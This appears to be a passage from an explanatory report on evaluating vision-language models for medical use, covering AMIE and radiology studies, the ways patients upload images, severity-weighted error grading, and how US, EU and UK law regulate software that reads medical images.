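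The figures for invented details may leave out findings misread from an image. The grader looked for such things as symptoms the patient had never mentioned and drugs that don't exist, but its instructions didn't specifically mention misread findings. The guiding software made the diagnoses more accurate, but it also raised the rate of invented details for documents from 0% to 4%.

### What actors and invented cases leave out

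Actors send the photo that the scenario calls for, so a study that uses them can't show what happens when a worried patient photographs the wrong page of a lab report. The histories were also written after the images were chosen, and Saab and colleagues acknowledge that these histories may not match what really happened to the people in the pictures. Real histories are often less helpful, and some point to the wrong disease.

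*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE that works by live video. The system used Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one part of it continuously monitored the video and audio for signs of illness. Fifteen actors performed 100 new scenarios three times each, once with AMIE by video, once with AMIE by text, and once with one of ten physicians by video.

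| Measure | AMIE by video | Physicians by video |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 91% | 77% |
| Right diagnosis in top three | 98% | 90% |
| Score for observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Overall score on case checklists | 83% | 68% |

The difference for the top three diagnoses was not statistically significant. AMIE asked patients to do more physical tests, while the physicians often relied on questions, perhaps because they normally examine people in person. AMIE's much higher examination scores therefore don't show that it was better at recognizing visual signs. Nagda and colleagues say more research is needed on whether the extra tests are worth the patient's time and effort.

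Video raised AMIE's overall score from 75% to 83%, mostly through better observation and examination, but its diagnostic accuracy was similar by video and by text. This resembles the earlier finding that an image often adds little once a model has a good written history. However, the actors playing patients knew their symptoms and could describe them, while real patients may not notice a sign that a doctor would see.

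The scenarios included only signs that an actor can imitate and left out skin disease. In separate tests on recorded clips, the system scored 88% on recognizing pain behavior but 24% on tremors and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement. During one consultation, the actor moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE didn't notice.

### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) was the first study of AMIE with real patients, and it did not involve images. In the study, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it. The patients' doctors received the transcript and a summary.

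No chat had to be stopped, but a problem that occurs in 3% of chats would have about a 5% chance of never appearing in the study's 100. Clinic staff had already ruled out patients who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would recognize an emergency.

Eight weeks later, researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Reviewers rated the quality of AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage, since they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

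The study provides some evidence on how well actors stand in for patients. Its patients tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy. They had to use a laptop or desktop computer. A future study of images would need to include phones, because most people would use one to photograph a rash or a lab report.

A larger trial is comparing Google's conversational AI with standard online care at Included Health, a US provider. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the trial. In August, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) described it as ongoing. Neither announcement mentions image uploads.

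### Doctors with and without a model's reading

AMIE replaced the doctor in the consultation. Hospitals are more likely to give a doctor the model's reading and let the doctor decide, which requires a different kind of trial. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, a systematic review from June 2026, describes one randomized trial of this kind, in which ophthalmologists who received a model's suggestions before finalizing their assessments made better diagnoses than those who worked without the model.

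Radiology has more evidence, mostly from chest X-rays, where a model drafts the report and a radiologist corrects it. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares this to a senior doctor checking a trainee's draft. The time saved depends on how much checking the draft needs.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, another systematic review, includes a study in which such drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per film. The radiologists also found more of some abnormalities, including 90.8% of cases with a widened space between the lungs, up from 84.3%. One of the study's authors worked for the company that developed the model.

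A larger study in the same review found a much smaller time saving. Across 18,680 chest X-rays, AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from films that the AI had marked as normal, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Reading these films faster is efficient when they are normal, but they also include any film on which the AI missed a tumor, so radiologists spend less time on the films where they would need to catch its mistake.

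A model may help doctors even if it is no better than they are. The review describes a test of ChatGPT-4V on ultrasound images of kidney masses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.688, a junior reader 0.715 and a senior reader 0.832. With the model's help, junior readers performed closer to the senior level. This could happen if the model and the juniors made different mistakes and the juniors could tell when the model was right.

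Drafts can also add errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reviews a study in which readers judged chest X-ray reports written by AI and by radiologists.

| Judgment | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Reported a finding that was absent | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Missed a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |

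The differences are small, but the figures need some caution. Several readers judged the same reports, so the 8,580 judgments are not independent cases. The review also prints a count beside the 11.3% that doesn't match that percentage. The AI reports were unedited, so the figures don't show how many errors a radiologist would have corrected.

How a draft report reaches the doctor may matter as much as its accuracy. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital trial that randomly assigned 20 radiologists to work with or without the model Janus-Pro-CXR. The model drafted a report from the X-ray and a brief history, and the radiologist pasted it into the hospital's reporting system and edited it. The steps up to pasting took about three seconds in total. A senior physician reviewed the edited report before release.

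This is quick, but the radiologist starts from the model's conclusion, which makes automation bias more likely. The study's preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), compares the groups using ratings of report quality, agreement and experts' preferences. These ratings can show that reports improved. To measure harm, a trial would also have to follow the patients and count missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatments.

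### Patients who upload their own images

Patients can upload photos and PDFs to consumer chatbots, usually with no radiologist to correct the model. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients couldn't always tell good medical advice from bad, and conclude that patients can't be relied on to catch a model's mistakes.

Researchers often test models through the programming interface, but patients use an app, and the results can differ. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, asked commercial models which way the symbols on an eye chart were pointing. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 97% on identical charts. One model scored 25 to 27 percentage points lower in its consumer app than through the programming interface, almost entirely because of errors on one direction.

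Repeating a question wouldn't have helped much, because the models gave the same answer 96% to 100% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. A patient who asks again to check a reading could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

An independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, evaluated its triage advice, which is advice on how urgently a patient needs care. The test used written vignettes, so the model received every important fact as text. The results, whether good or bad, therefore don't show how well the model can get those facts from a photo.

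Suppose a man with pneumonia measures his blood oxygen with a fingertip device, and it shows 86%, which is dangerously low. In a written vignette, the model receives "86%" and only has to recognize the emergency. At home, the man might upload a photo taken with the device upside down, so that 86 looks like 98, a healthy value. A model that would have sent him to the emergency department based on the vignette could then tell him to rest at home.

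Researchers could test both skills by submitting each vignette twice, once with the values typed and once with them in a photo. They should do this in the app itself and include some photos that are blurred, incomplete or of someone else's results.

### What general medical evaluations cover

Broad medical evaluations have the same gap. HealthBench, the OpenAI test used in the eye-guideline study, consists of written conversations. MedHELM, a large collection of medical tasks assembled at Stanford, concentrates on text such as clinical notes and patients' messages. A model can score well on both and still misread a fax, so a hospital that uses these scores to choose a model for scanned records also needs to test it on pages like its own.

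### Grading errors by severity

Most of these evaluations also report an average, which can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 100 faxed lab reports, subtracting one point for each minor error, such as a misspelled clinic name, and ten for each severe one, such as a potassium of 5.9 read as 3.9.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports read correctly | 90 | 85 |
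| Reports with a minor error | 6 | 14 |
| Reports with a severe error | 4 | 1 |
| Penalty points | 6 + 40 = 46 | 14 + 10 = 24 |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B has about half the penalty. If a severe error counts *w* times as much as a minor one, the penalties are 6 + 4*w* for Model A and 14 + *w* for Model B, so Model B has the lower penalty when *w* is above about 2.7. Few doctors would consider a dangerous potassium error only twice as bad as a misspelled clinic name, so the exact weight hardly matters here. When two models are closer, the weight can change which one ranks higher, so the hospital should choose the weights before it sees the scores.

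Severe errors are also rare, so a difference of four to one in 100 reports could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need a larger test before choosing Model B on this basis.

The weights should also reflect how likely someone is to catch the error. If staff catch 95% of absurd values, such as a potassium of 59, the expected penalty for a ten-point error of this kind is only half a point. A plausible error, such as 3.9, keeps nearly its full penalty because staff are unlikely to catch it.

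## How the law treats software that reads medical images

US law regulates medical software mainly according to what it is meant to read, whereas a hospital can grade a model's errors by the harm they could cause. Software that helps a doctor use written information may be exempt from medical device rules, but software for analyzing medical images is not. A program that misreads a faxed potassium result of 5.9 as 3.9 could therefore endanger a patient without having needed the regulator's permission.

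### The four conditions in US law

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised on January 6, 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

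1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an ECG machine.
2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

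For the first condition, the FDA's definition of medical images includes scans, photographs taken for a medical purpose, and any other image that software analyzes for a medical purpose. The agency defines a pattern as a series of repeated measurements, such as an ECG waveform.

The FDA uses potassium as an example to distinguish the first two conditions. Software that calculates a potassium level from an instrument's raw response is a device. A finished result of 4.0 mmol/L in the patient's record is medical information, which exempt software may use.

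A series of test results can be harder to classify. Software may interpret a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggest intravenous fluids without being a device. But software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's readings of troponin, a protein from damaged heart muscle, analyzes a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

The third condition rules out software that advises patients or caregivers. It also rules out software that gives a specific instruction instead of options, but under the 2026 revision, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the spironolactone example, "do not start" would probably qualify, because the guideline allows nothing else at a potassium of 5.9.

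To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe the software's method, data and test results in plain language. The output should also alert the professional to missing or corrupted input. For a fax, this could mean showing the creased digit. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the professional has too little time to check it. Urgency used to count under the third condition as well, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of FDA webinar slides.

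### Four cases under the US rules

The guidance doesn't mention scanned documents or OCR. Software that only transcribes a faxed lab report may not need the decision support exemption, because the same law separately exempts software that transfers, stores, displays or converts the format of data and results. It is open to argument whether reading a blurred digit counts as converting a format.

Software that transcribes medical documents from images is probably not a device under the FDA's guidance. The FDA's examples of medical images show the body or samples from it, while its examples of medical information include lab results and discharge summaries, which often arrive by fax. But the definition of a medical image, taken literally, could include a photo of a lab report, since a clinic takes it for a medical purpose, so a company that wants certainty would have to ask the FDA.

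A scanned clock drawing is harder to classify, because software that scores it is judging the patient's performance and not just copying text.

Software that reads a guideline page has the clearest case for exemption. The FDA counts practice guidelines as medical information, and its examples of exempt software include a tool that lists treatment options for heart failure and one that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. Storing the page as a picture should make no difference, although the guidance doesn't address this. The software would lose the exemption if it advised on whether a potassium of 5.9 needed emergency treatment, or if it didn't show the guideline it had used.

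Software that interprets an ECG waveform is a device, even if the waveform came from an FDA-cleared machine. The same should hold for software that interprets a photo of an ECG printout, since the photo shows the same waveform. But a cardiologist's note on the printout about an abnormal rhythm is medical information, and the machine's own printed measurements probably are too.

A vision-language model receives both the ECG tracing and the report text, and it may be unclear from its answer which it used. Whether software is classified as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. Software that reads only the text can also be a device. In one FDA example, software combines changes noted on ECG reports with blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, which is an urgent decision.

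Software that analyzes a radiograph is a device, even if it only gives a doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis can avoid FDA enforcement, but not if it also analyzes the radiograph. If a product combines exempt and regulated functions, the FDA reviews the regulated ones.

Intended use determines whether the law treats software as a medical device. A product sold to read radiographs is therefore a device even if its model does not use the images. LLaVA-Med, for example, did not use them when researchers swapped the radiographs.

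### The same cases in the EU and the UK

The EU has no comparable exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Its Medical Device Regulation puts devices in classes from I to III according to risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of devices in class IIa or higher need approval from a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices before sale. Software that only stores or transmits records is not a device.

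The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under its basic scheme, AI software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must approve it.

| Task | US device rules | EU device rules | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a faxed lab report | Probably not a device | Probably not a device if it only copies | Probably not |
| Answering from a guideline page | Exempt if all four conditions hold | Not a device for general lookup; at least IIa for advice on a patient's treatment | Only for advice on a patient's treatment |
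| Interpreting an ECG printout | Device | At least IIa; higher if errors could cause serious harm | Yes |
| Reading a radiograph | Device | At least IIa; higher if errors could cause serious harm | Yes |

US and EU law differ most on software that reads guideline pages. A tool that matches a patient's potassium to a dosing table could be exempt in the United States but need a notified body's approval in the EU. Both systems leave some doubt about software that reads faxes, because OCR does more than store a page but has no diagnostic purpose of its own.

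The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for other high-risk systems. Emergency triage of patients is an Annex III use, while software that is high-risk because it is a medical device belongs to the later group. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2, 2026.

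The 2026 changes are also meant to reduce double regulation (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*). Makers of medical software may therefore be able to meet some of the AI Act's requirements through the device procedure. The device rules already apply to software that reads ECGs or radiographs.

Great Britain's device rules derive from an older EU directive, under which much decision support software has been class I. Makers of class I software could declare that it met the rules without an outside review, although software that makes a direct diagnosis could be class IIa. The UK also has no equivalent of the AI Act. According to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, US and UK regulators at a conference in October 2026 were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI.

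### Evidence before and after release

A maker of exempt software doesn't have to submit any evidence to the FDA before selling it. The FDA recommends describing validation results to users, but a hospital that buys software to read faxes may have to measure the error rate itself.

In the US, the maker of a moderate-risk device usually seeks 510(k) clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports a 510(k) clearance for software that finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* that the FDA has classified software that flags possible heart conditions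 from ECGs and other heart data as class II, or moderate risk.

These products have a narrower function than a model that writes free text. By September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI but none that used generative AI, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. It had given a few generative AI products "breakthrough" status, including tools that draft radiology reports. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from November, reports the same status for another product that drafts reports. Breakthrough status gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review, but not permission to sell the product.

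There is still no settled way for a maker to prove that a generative model is safe. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with several ideas. On its page about the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says the paper is neither draft guidance nor a policy change, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

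One idea is to assess a model's competence roughly the way the medical profession assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. Benchmarks would be part of the review before release, because nobody can test every input and output. For software that reads images, the FDA would also need results from tests that remove or swap the images, because models can score well without seeing the images.

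Another idea concerns products built on a different company's model. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, and the device maker could refer to that file with permission.

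The FDA also asks how device makers should detect and respond to changes in the underlying model. An upgrade can make a model worse at a particular image task, as happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less likely to flag blurred MRI scans. For some AI devices, the FDA already accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them.

The paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. But monitoring works only if someone finds the errors, and a hospital could easily miss errors that look plausible unless staff regularly compared a sample of values with the original faxes.

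In the EU, makers of devices in every class have to evaluate clinical evidence, monitor their products after release and report serious incidents. For class IIa and above, a notified body also reviews the evidence. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality and human oversight, among other things.

### General-purpose chatbots

A chatbot that accepts any picture can interpret a radiograph, but that ability alone doesn't make it a medical device. Regulators look at intended use, which they infer from labels, advertising and the maker's other statements. Makers of general-purpose models have mostly disclaimed diagnostic use. Anthropic has warned in its guide to image inputs that Claude isn't designed to interpret complex scans such as CTs and MRIs, and OpenAI has said in its own guide that its models are unsuitable for specialized medical images. When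 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

A disclaimer isn't a complete defense. If a company advertised a chatbot with "upload your ECG and find out what's wrong", a disclaimer in the terms of use would probably not outweigh the advertisement. If another company built an ECG reader on the same model and sold it for diagnosis, that company would be responsible for the device.

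MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. An app sold to interpret patients' X-rays for them is a device, partly because patients get its output directly rather than through a professional, but a general chatbot may give the same interpretation without any FDA review. In the EU, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and its developer has duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but meeting these requirements doesn't show that the chatbot can read an X-ray.

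### Arguments for lighter and stricter rules

Some of the case for lighter rules rests on the wording of the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, who argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions with no basis in the statute and held back useful software. The 2026 revision partly met these objections, but the FDA issued it without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

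Other arguments concern cost and delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), its response to the discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mainly provided more time.

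Legal uncertainty also holds companies back. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes companies staying with administrative tools because nobody wants to be "the guinea pig". This supports making the rules clearer more than it supports loosening them.

Supporters of stricter rules point to errors that clinicians don't catch. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Lotter notes that a language model could generate a wrong recommendation and the professional could miss it. The experiments on automation bias described earlier support this concern and suggest that the chance to review a recommendation is a weaker safeguard than the fourth condition implies.

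Others want more monitoring after release or rules that cover more software. MedTech Dive reports that patients who responded to an earlier FDA request called for stronger reporting on devices in use, while device companies preferred the existing rules. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. This would extend oversight to chatbots that read X-rays users upload, but regulators would have to decide which of a general model's many uses to test.

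Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposes separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

The strength of these arguments depends on the task. Lighter rules are easier to defend for a fax reader that shows the original digit beside its transcription than for one that adds values to a medication list without alerting anyone. Both read the same type of input, but any clerk can check the first one's transcription.

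The FDA's discussion paper comes closer to this distinction than the current exemption does. It proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of a wrong output. But as Covington points out, the proposal doesn't settle which software counts as a device, so a dangerous fax reader could still fall outside the proposal.

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Formal guidance on generative AI could take years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only several years later.
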